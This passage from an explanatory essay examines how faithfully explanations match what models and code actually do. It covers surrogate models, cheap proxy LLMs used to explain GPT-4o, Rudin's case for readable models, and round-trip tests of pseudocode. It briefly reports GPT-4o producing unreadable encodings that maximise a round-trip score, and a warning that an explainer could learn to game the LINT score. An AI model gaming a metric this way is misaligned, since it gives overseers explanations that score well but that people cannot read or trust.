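| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Average of all eight | 0.507 | 0.746 | 0.994 | 0.955 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, the exception being Ames Housing, but lower stability on all eight. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs is useful because it raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. The variation helps only someone who runs the method several times and compares the fidelity of the results.

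The California Housing row also shows why stability alone is a poor reason to trust a surrogate. The linear surrogate gave almost the same coefficients every time, but it always missed most of what the network was doing.

These surrogates are also harder to read. In an ordinary tree, a case follows one path, and the conditions on that path are the explanation. With gradual splits, a case goes partly down both branches. At the sharpness Bouyahia and Kalogeratos chose, a case 0.2 above a threshold initially gets a value of about 0.20 from the split, whereas a hard split would give 1. They say readers can still trace a path from the root to a leaf, but other leaves also contribute to the answer.

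### Familiar data and new data

A surrogate can agree almost perfectly with a model on familiar data and still fail to predict the model's behavior on new data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simplifications made from a network's own parts, which should be more reliable than a surrogate fitted only to its outputs.

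Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to complete strings of brackets. After "([ ]{", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}". There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To find the bracket that needs closing, a transformer uses attention, which compares rows of numbers to select which earlier positions to draw on. The researchers took these rows for 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions in which they varied most. This is a common way to make a network's internal numbers simple enough to plot.

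The network simplified to four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified version often differed from it. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have concluded that the original could not handle new arrangements.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the network attend to a single earlier position instead of several. The simplified version matched the original well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, when the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better. This error would be worse in a safety check, because it would make a model look more capable in unfamiliar situations than it is.

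The problem also appeared in networks trained to predict the next character of Java code, when the researchers tested them on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger where the network had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller where many nearby clues pointed to the same answer.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests a cause, using the example of a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only the two directions of greatest variation in its representations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. The directions that vary most don't always matter most, and a rarely needed feature may hardly vary at all in familiar data.

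The obvious remedy is to run the simplified version on deliberately unfamiliar inputs and compare it with the original, as Friedman and colleagues did. This is often easy for a surrogate of a black box, since the model will return an output for any input. If the shop owner plans to use the sentiment model on reviews of a new kind of product, testing both on a few dozen of those reviews would show whether the old surrogate still applies. This does not cover situations that nobody thought to test, which are often the ones people most want an explanation to predict.

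### Missing what makes the model accurate

The earlier insurance example showed that a surrogate can have high fidelity and still predict badly. Eshbaugh defines a network's linearity score, λ(*f*), as the R² between the network and the linear model that best imitates it. A high score does not mean that the data are linear, because a network can learn an almost linear function from data with a curved pattern.

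When the score is low, readers can at least tell that the surrogate is a poor explanation. Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy data generated from *y* = *x* sin(*x*), with *x* between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network reached an R² of 0.98 on the data, but its linearity score was −0.01.

The insurance network's score of 0.92 is no such warning, because it means the surrogate missed only 8% of the variation in the network's predictions. But the network explained only 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than a plain linear model did (an R² of 0.87 instead of 0.78). The surrogate therefore missed about as much as the network had gained by not being linear.

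This doesn't explain why the surrogate did worse than the plain linear model, at 0.67. If both are least-squares fits to plenty of data from the same source, then

R² of the linear model − R² of the surrogate = (average of (*b* − *g*)²) / (variance of the costs),

where *b* is the linear model's prediction and *g* the surrogate's. The right-hand side cannot be negative, so the surrogate can at best tie. It falls behind when the network's own errors follow a linear trend, which the surrogate copies. Here the difference is 0.11, while the network's errors amount to only 0.13 on the same scale. Taken literally, nearly all of the network's error was a linear trend that a simple correction could have removed. That seems unlikely, so part of the gap may come from differences between the data used for training and for testing.

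Eshbaugh also tested what happens when the data change. He trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of incomes and compared it with its linear surrogate:

| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the lowest group, the surrogate no longer described the network, although the network still predicted well. In the highest group, the surrogate imitated the network as closely as before but now predicted better than the network. No one could have told from the linearity score which of the two to use for expensive neighbourhoods.

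Surrogates are meant to explain models, not the houses or insurance that the models make predictions about. This suits an auditor, who wants a surrogate to reproduce the model's mistakes rather than correct them. But other readers easily mistake "the model links this to higher costs" for "this raises costs", and in Liu and Yang's clinical audit, most of the unexpected relationships that the models had learned did not hold in later patients.

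### The same answer for different reasons

LIME becomes expensive when the black box is a commercial LLM. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers with 1,000 samples each would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. The paper proposes running LIME on a small, cheap LLM and using the result to explain the expensive one. The cheap LLM is a proxy that, unlike the surrogates discussed so far, was not fitted to the expensive model's outputs.

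The method includes two checks. Before using a proxy for a task, the user tests on up to 50 cases whether its explanations are at least 90% as faithful as those made from the expensive model. Then, for each new input, the user checks that the two models give the same answer. If they differ, the user generates the explanation from the expensive model instead.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 LLMs on judging the sentiment of sentences, answering exam questions and writing short answers. Using proxies that ran on the user's own computer cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o's answers with LIME by about 93% for sentiment and 82% for exam questions. They put the overall saving at 88.2%. Their first check was rarely wrong when it approved a proxy.

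The "over 90% fidelity" claim is relative to what LIME achieves when applied directly to the expensive model. If LIME's direct explanation predicted GPT-4o's answers on 80% of altered inputs, a proxy could reach the 90% mark with 72%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would get 50%.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether two LLMs that give the same answers do so for the same reasons. They gave 11 models short passages with yes-or-no questions and recorded each model's log-odds of answering "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and used the change in log-odds to measure how much the model relied on that sentence.

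For each pair of models, they calculated *r*², the squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's values perfectly predict the other's and 0 if they don't predict them at all. The median was 0.718 for the answers, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Across all their tests, models agreed more on answers than on reasons in 360 of 385 comparisons.

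Much of this gap comes from the way the measure works. Suppose that two models both give log-odds of about 3 when the right answer is "yes" and about −3 when it is "no", and that each adds its own unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. The correlation is 9/(9 + 2.25) = 0.8, so *r*² is 0.64, although the models agree on nothing except the answer. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately for questions with each correct answer:

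| Questions included | *r*² for answers | *r*² for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "No", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly disappears within one correct answer and reverses when both models are right, so the results don't show that LLMs generally agree on answers while disagreeing on reasons. But even in the most favourable row, one model's reasons account for only a little over half of the variation in the other's.

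Agreement on reasons was higher when both models had the right answer, which gives some support to the proxy method's second check, but that check is still too weak to use alone. The first check is more valuable because it tests the explanations themselves against the expensive model, which is close to what Chlenski and colleagues recommend. However, it covers only the average over a task, and a reader usually wants to know about a single answer.

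Chlenski and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-14B as a proxy for GPT-4o on individual answers. When one sentence strongly supported the proxy's answer, the proxy identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the other two thirds of the questions, the proxy was right only 47% of the time. Users can tell from the proxy alone whether one sentence dominates, which helps them judge when its explanation is worth using. The proxy's confidence in its answer was not a useful guide to when its explanation would match GPT-4o's.

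Examining the proxy's attention did not help either. The open models attended to much the same parts of the text (median *r*² of 0.904), but attention in one model predicted almost nothing about which deletions would affect another (median *r*² of 0.002).

All of these models are now old. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the GPT-5 and Claude families because their makers do not give users the probabilities the method needs.

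### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if a readable explanation always agreed with the model, people could make their decisions with the explanation and discard the model. If they still need the model, the simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong about it, and readers usually don't know when. TREPAN's tree for DNA promoters disagreed with the network it was meant to explain on about one case in seven. That might be tolerable in a survey of what the network had learned, but not in an explanation of why somebody was refused bail.

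Rudin instead recommends models that people can read directly, at least where mistakes do serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends the same and notes that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and choosing advertisements. It cites a case from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. It also criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model.

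Rudin's argument applies most strongly to global surrogates. Even if a local surrogate matched the model perfectly near one case, the model would still be needed, because the next case might need a different surrogate. An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. An anchor, for example, can be right about every case it covers and not apply to the rest. Rudin's point still holds when someone reads a partial explanation as a complete one, which is easy to do with a list of six weighted words.

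Her advice also depends on whether a readable model can be accurate enough. Khadka and colleagues repeat the usual objection that such models struggle with complex relationships in data with many features. The results vary by task. On the heart disease data, a tree learned directly from the records was far less accurate than the neural network, but TREPAN's tree came within 2.7 percentage points of the network. A hospital could use that tree to make the predictions instead of using it to explain the network, so the explanation would be the model itself. Nobody has a comparable readable replacement for an LLM or a good image classifier.

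Who supplies the explanation also matters, because a developer can build a model so that its surrogate explanation hides what the model does. If the model itself is readable, outsiders can inspect the rules that determine its decisions.

### When a partial account is enough

The main reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be wrong in places and still do a particular job. Liu and colleagues tested two such jobs. In the first, they shortened GPT-4o's prompts by removing worked examples that seemed unimportant, while keeping at least 90% of its original performance. To rank the examples they used Kernel SHAP, a relative of LIME that weights its samples differently. Averaged over eight sets of questions, the results were:

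| How they chose the examples to remove | Share removed |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.9% |
| Explanations from a proxy | 55.4% |
| Explanations from GPT-4o itself | 60.5% |

Liu and colleagues report that the proxies reached 91.7% of the result from GPT-4o's own explanations, but this figure includes what random removal achieves anyway. The proxies delivered about two thirds of the improvement that GPT-4o's explanations made over random removal, which is still useful at a fraction of the cost.

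In the second job, they added harmful examples to the prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy on a sentiment task fell below 80%. They then removed every example that an explanation marked as counting against the right answer. Accuracy recovered to 94.0% with explanations from a proxy and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% when they removed examples at random.

An explanation can be partly wrong and still be useful for either job. The user can run GPT-4o on the shortened prompt and measure how well it does, so a bad explanation wastes some effort but does little other harm. Similarly, LIME only had to raise the suspicion that the classifier recognised wolves by the snow, and anyone could then confirm it with a photograph of a husky on snow.

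A bank that refuses a loan and gives the applicant LIME's top reason has no such check. If that reason is a credit card debt that hardly affected the model's decision, the applicant may spend a year paying it off and be refused again. The bank could test the reason in seconds by changing the debt in the application and rerunning the model. Where a bank doesn't do this, or where a readable model would be nearly as accurate, Rudin's argument for using a readable model is stronger than the case for explaining an opaque one with LIME.

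## How to test whether pseudocode matches the code

Pseudocode doesn't run, so researchers can't give it and the code the same inputs and compare the results. They have to measure its fidelity indirectly. They can ask people to rate it, ask an LLM to compare it with the code, or have an LLM rebuild the program from it and run both programs.

A mismatch can be very small. Suppose that the shop owner's program contains this function:

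```
def final_price(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The pseudocode reads "if the order is over £100, take 10% off", but the code also gives the discount to an order of exactly £100.

### Ratings by people

Shi and colleagues had six professional engineers and researchers rate Google's outlines. The raters chose 30 Python functions from 21 real projects. Five LLMs each outlined every function in two ways, and the person who had chosen the function rated all ten outlines in shuffled order. The best results came from Gemini 1.5 Pro when it rewrote the function with the outline inside it. The raters called 24 of those 30 outlines completely correct, five mostly correct and one incorrect.

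With only 30 functions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The figure is also biased slightly upward because it is the best of ten combinations of model and method. Five of the people who contributed functions also co-wrote the paper.

Shi and colleagues also studied Android apps, which reverse engineers check for malware by working out what a program does without its original source code. Gemini 1.0 Ultra outlined the suspicious parts of functions from a set of 80, and 30 professional reverse engineers judged the outlines, three to each function. They rated 83.8% of the outlines completely correct, 16.2% mostly correct and none incorrect.

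The 83.8% figure excludes functions for which the LLM wrote no outline because it found nothing suspicious. These include four of the 40 functions that reverse engineers had earlier flagged. Shi and colleagues count two of the four as real misses.

In another of the four cases, the person who flagged the function seems to have been wrong. The function called a command that can list the apps running on a phone, which may invade the user's privacy. The LLM treated the call as harmless because the code used it only to find the name of its own process, and all three reviewers agreed. So people's readings of code are also an imperfect standard.

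Both sets of ratings are for 2024 models, and current models probably do better. A more lasting problem is that a rater could reasonably call "over £100" mostly correct, although the error could cost a customer £10. A stricter test is to hide the code and ask people to predict the program's output from the pseudocode, much as the students in the anchors study predicted a model's answers. For a £100 order, they would predict a price of £100, but the program would return £90.

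### Checks by another LLM

People cannot check large amounts of pseudocode. *PseudoBridge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) needed 19,000 pieces of pseudocode to train a system that finds code from ordinary-language queries. GPT-4o wrote the pseudocode, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 evaluated it.

The evaluator first looks for serious errors. It checks whether the pseudocode matches the query, has the same loops and branches as the code, and contains any steps that the code does not. It then gives marks from 1 to 5 for correctness, readability, completeness, conciseness and maintainability. A serious error or any mark below 4 sends the pseudocode back for rewriting, up to three times.

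The evaluator also checked new programs that GPT-4o wrote from some of the pseudocode. It made up inputs and worked through each program in text, without running it. An LLM that did this for the discount function might try orders of £50 and £150 and find nothing wrong. Even if it tried £100, it could misread `>=`, a mistake that running the code would avoid.

To audit the evaluator, two researchers from outside the project examined 400 pieces of pseudocode. Their verdicts agreed with the evaluator's 91.3% of the time. This is the rate of agreement, not the share of pseudocode that was correct, which Li and colleagues do not report. They also give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

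kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.82.

With an observed agreement of 0.913, chance agreement must have been about 0.52. If the verdicts were yes or no, the people and the evaluator must each have accepted roughly half of the samples. If both had accepted 95%, chance agreement would have been about 0.9 and kappa close to 0.1. Either the sample included drafts that the evaluator had rejected, the verdicts were more detailed than yes or no, or much of the finished pseudocode was faulty.

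The evaluator also compares the pseudocode with both the query and the code, which may differ. If the query asks for a discount on orders "over £100" and the code uses `>=`, no pseudocode can match both. When the pseudocode is for someone who wants to know what a program does, the evaluator should see only the code and the pseudocode.

### Rebuilding the program

A round trip translates code into pseudocode and back into code, then compares the two programs. The LLM that writes the new program must not see the original. The tester then runs both programs on *N* inputs and reports

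agreement = (number of inputs on which the outputs match) / *N*.

The check on the Excel add-in's English steps, where outputs matched about 85% of the time, was a round trip of this kind.

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, turned the idea into a way to compare LLMs. The LLM describes a passage of code in at most 128 characters. The researchers replace the passage with a comment containing that description, and the same LLM writes new code in its place. They repeat this with three descriptions and define round-trip correctness as

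RTC(*x*) = average of sim(*x̂*, *x*) over the descriptions and the programs written from them,

where *x* is the original code and *x̂* the new code. For most of their experiments, sim is 1 if the new code passes all of the project's tests and 0 if it fails any.

One passage came from a function that skips items it has seen recently. The function keeps recent items in a fixed-size window and, when the window is full, adjusts a count for the oldest item. Gemini Pro's first description left out the condition that the window must be full, and its third was wrong. The code written from each description failed.

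The second description passed, although it was ambiguous. It said to "discard the oldest element", but the original passage only reads that element. The new code did discard it, which made no difference because a full window drops its oldest item anyway when the next one arrives. The passage therefore scored 1/3, and its one success depended on the surrounding code.

Allamanis and colleagues use tests because no general method can decide whether any two programs always behave alike. But when they sampled passages that the projects' tests run and deleted each one in turn, no test result changed for about 40% of them. They left those passages out because almost any description of them would have passed.

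### Passing without a description

An LLM can also rebuild a program without any help from the pseudocode. A function's name may be enough, as with `is_palindrome`, which tests whether a text reads the same backwards. Allamanis and colleagues measure this by replacing the description with "TODO: Implement." They call the difference the forward lift:

lift = pass rate with the description − pass rate without it.

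Subtracting the lift from the round-trip score gives the pass rate without a description. These are the results for four models on the HumanEval puzzles:

| Model | With its own description | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% |

Gemini Nano 2 did almost as well without its descriptions as with them. For the weakest model tested, a version of PaLM 2, the descriptions made the result slightly worse. On passages from 58 open-source projects, where names presumably reveal less about the code, the descriptions improved results by an average of 7.0 percentage points for Gemini Nano 2 and 21.5 for Gemini Pro.

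These models are old, and a current one could probably solve many more of the puzzles from the function's name alone. This makes it more important to compare the result with the code the model writes from an empty description. The discount function is a better subject for a round trip, because an LLM can't infer from the name `final_price` that this shop takes off 10% at £100.

The opposite extreme is a description that repeats the code word for word. The LLM could copy it back and score perfectly, but the reader would gain nothing. Allamanis and colleagues consider such copying unlikely unless someone trains a model to maximise the score. Their length limit also makes copying harder.

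### Failing with a correct description

A round trip tests both the pseudocode and the LLM that writes the new program from it. In the PseudoEval experiment, the average model got a quarter of its Python programs wrong even though the pseudocode came from working solutions. A round trip with those models would have counted most of the pseudocode for the failed programs as faulty.

The effect on the results can be large. Suppose that 80% of the pseudocode in a project is right, that the LLM turns right pseudocode into a correct program 75% of the time, and that wrong pseudocode passes 15% of the time. Then, for every 100 pieces:

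| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Right pseudocode | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong pseudocode | 3 | 17 |

About 95% of the pseudocode that passes is right, but more than half of the pseudocode that fails is also right, so a failure is a reason to read the passage, not proof that it is wrong. The 15% figure is optimistic for small errors, such as writing "over £100" instead of "£100 or more", which will pass unless the tests include an input of exactly £100.

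Rebuilding the program from the pseudocode several times helps to identify the cause of a failure. If some attempts pass and others fail, the pseudocode is probably ambiguous or the LLM unreliable. If all fail in the same way, someone should compare the failing step with the code. Using a second LLM to rebuild the program also helps, because a model that wrote "valid" for `r > 0` may turn "valid" back into `r > 0`, while another model or a person would interpret it differently. Allamanis and colleagues used the same model to describe the code and to regenerate it, so that each model's score wouldn't depend on another model's wording.

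They also tried a round trip for edits, which is closer to how people use editable pseudocode. They gave the LLM code from before and after a change, had it describe the change, and then had it apply that description to the old version. Over 1,000 changes, Gemini Pro exactly reproduced the new code 12.9% of the time, compared with about 0.5% when the description was just "Edit.", so the descriptions clearly carried information. But exact match is a strict standard, because a program that differs only in a variable name counts as a failure.

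### The LINT score

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, measure how understandable a program is with a round trip from code to explanation and back. Their LINT (LLM-based interpretability) score uses GPT-4 in three roles. An explainer describes the program in everyday language, and a verifier rejects explanations that contain programming jargon, to stop the explainer from dictating the code line by line. A reconstructor then writes a program from the explanation.

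The first test used ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as sorting and calculating square roots. It also used ten programs that did the same tasks but had won a contest for deliberately unreadable code. The system rebuilt all of the ordinary programs and none of the obscure ones.

They then used 20 computer-generated programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game, and made them harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on play. The table shows how often various programs chose the same action as the original:

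| Program compared with the original | Same action |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt from an explanation of the original | 94% |
| Rebuilt after 10 useless lines were added | 87% |
| Rebuilt after 23 useless lines were added | 73% |
| Another of the 20 programs, picked at random | 73% |
| Written by GPT-4 without an explanation | 34% |

An agreement of 73% is no better than random choice. Most actions in the game are workers collecting resources, so programs with quite different strategies often do the same thing. Bashir and colleagues therefore also compare who wins and which units each side builds.

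An explanation can omit part of a program's logic without affecting the score. In one reconstruction, the original program put training workers first, but the rebuilt program did not. They still behaved alike because, early in the game, the player could not yet buy or produce anything that would compete with workers for resources. The two might have played differently if the game had started with more resources.

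The score also counts only the best of five reconstructions from each explanation. If an explanation leads to the right program 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

This is a reasonable way to find out whether an explanation contains enough information. But a person editing pseudocode usually gets one regenerated program, so the 30% matters more to them.

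Bashir and colleagues add that GPT-4 may use background knowledge that the intended reader lacks, such as the usual tactics of strategy games. An explanation that is sufficient for the LLM may then be too brief for a beginner. They also warn against using the score as a target, because the explainer could learn to produce explanations that the reconstructor can use but people cannot read.

### Pseudocode revised to pass

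Li, Li and colleagues (2024) made the round trip a target in *Generating Equivalent Representations of Code by a Self-Reflection Approach*. GPT-4o rewrote 500 short pieces of Python in another form, and a second copy of GPT-4o rebuilt the code from that form. A program scored how closely the rebuilt code resembled the original, then the first copy received the score and tried again.

When the researchers required only that the result not be code, GPT-4o rarely produced forms that people would find natural. Of the high-scoring results, about 33% were data structures with labelled entries, and 31% were reworded function calls. Only 4.5% were pseudocode, and fewer than 1% were ordinary English comments. One command that generates a series of dates became `<<<DR<<'2016-01-01', 'WOM-2FRI', 13>>>>`, which GPT-4o could turn back into the right code but which is no use to a reader.

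Li and colleagues then required well-formed pseudocode and had GPT-4o judge whether each result qualified. The scores rose substantially between the first attempt and the last. In one example, a compressed expression became an ordinary loop that added up a list.

The method compares the two programs' text and syntax without running either program. Half of the score measures overlapping text, in runs of one to four words or symbols, and half measures overlapping syntax. The text half can score a wrong program above a correct one. Changing `>=` to `>` in the discount function leaves its text similarity to the original at about 0.83, while renaming `total` to `amount` throughout, which doesn't affect the prices, lowers it to about 0.32. The syntax half ignores names, so it doesn't penalise the renaming, but only running the programs would show that the one with `>` charges £100 instead of £90.

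### Finding the £100 error

Suppose that an LLM rebuilds the discount function from its pseudocode and takes "over £100" literally. On whole-pound orders from £1 to £200, the two programs agree in 199 of 200 cases, or 99.5%. They disagree only here:

| Order | Original program | Rebuilt program |
|---|---|---|
| £99 | £99.00 | £99.00 |
| £100 | £90.00 | £100.00 |
| £101 | £90.90 | £90.90 |

The percentage depends on the inputs. The same faulty pseudocode would agree with the code 100% of the time if the tester used only orders up to £50, 99.995% with every amount from 1p to £200, and 67% with the three orders in the table.

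A random sample of 20 of the 200 orders would probably miss the error, because it would include the £100 order only 10% of the time. Testing all 200 would reveal it, provided the tester looks at the list of disagreements as well as the percentage.

The most efficient test is a boundary test. The tester takes every number in the conditions of both the code and the pseudocode, and tries values just below it, equal to it and just above it. Here, those values are £99.99, £100 and £100.01. The tester needs the numbers from the code because the pseudocode may omit them, as it did by using the word "valid" in the ratings function.

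The share of matching outputs also doesn't measure how much an error matters. If the pseudocode were "take 9% off orders of £100 or more", the rebuilt program's output would differ from the original's on 101 of the 200 orders, but never by more than £2. The boundary error changes only one order, but by £10. A useful report would also give the size of the differences.

The mismatch may do no harm while the original code stays in place. But if the owner changes an unrelated line, such as the wording of a receipt, and the tool regenerates the whole program from the pseudocode, the new program may contain `total > 100`. A customer with a £100 order would then pay £10 more. This is less likely if the tool passes the existing code to the LLM, though the LLM could still change the code to match the pseudocode.

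A saved test that checks that a £100 order is priced at £90 would fail if regenerated code charged £100. The expected price has to come from the running program or the owner, because the pseudocode gives £100. The test doesn't show which version is right. If the shop advertises a discount on orders over £100, the pseudocode is correct and the code has the bug.

Pseudocode that gives the same output as the code on every input has fidelity, but it may not be faithful, because it can reach those outputs by different steps. Someone who cares about speed or memory use still has to compare the steps.

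### What CodeZoom's study leaves unmeasured

In CodeZoom, users check the agent's work by reading pseudocode that the agent regenerates from the code. This check works only if the pseudocode matches the code, and Ba and colleagues don't report measuring whether it does.

The higher success rate on the InstructLab task does not depend on whether the pseudocode matched the code, because the researchers judged the finished code. The comprehension questions were also about the programs themselves, so correct answers reflect knowledge of the code. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, because the student may have misread the pseudocode or the pseudocode may have been inaccurate.

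The students' ratings of their own understanding are the most vulnerable to inaccurate pseudocode, because clear but wrong pseudocode could make a reader feel just as confident as clear and correct pseudocode. Several students said that translating code back into pseudocode helped them find bugs more easily than inspecting the model's output, which suggests that the pseudocode was often accurate enough to be useful. But Ba and colleagues did not count the bugs that the pseudocode revealed or concealed.

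The researchers could measure how well the pseudocode matches the code without recruiting anyone, if they kept the students' files. For InstructLab, they could delete a code file, have an LLM rebuild it from the pseudocode, and run the project's tests. For 2048, they could have an LLM rebuild the game from the pseudocode, give the original and rebuilt games the same moves and random tiles, and compare the boards. They would also need to repeat both tests with the pseudocode left blank, especially for 2048, because an LLM can write that game from memory.

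This test would be stricter than CodeZoom's normal use, in which the agent also has the existing code. If a round trip fails, someone should compare the pseudocode with the code before relying on it, although an ordinary edit might not break the program.
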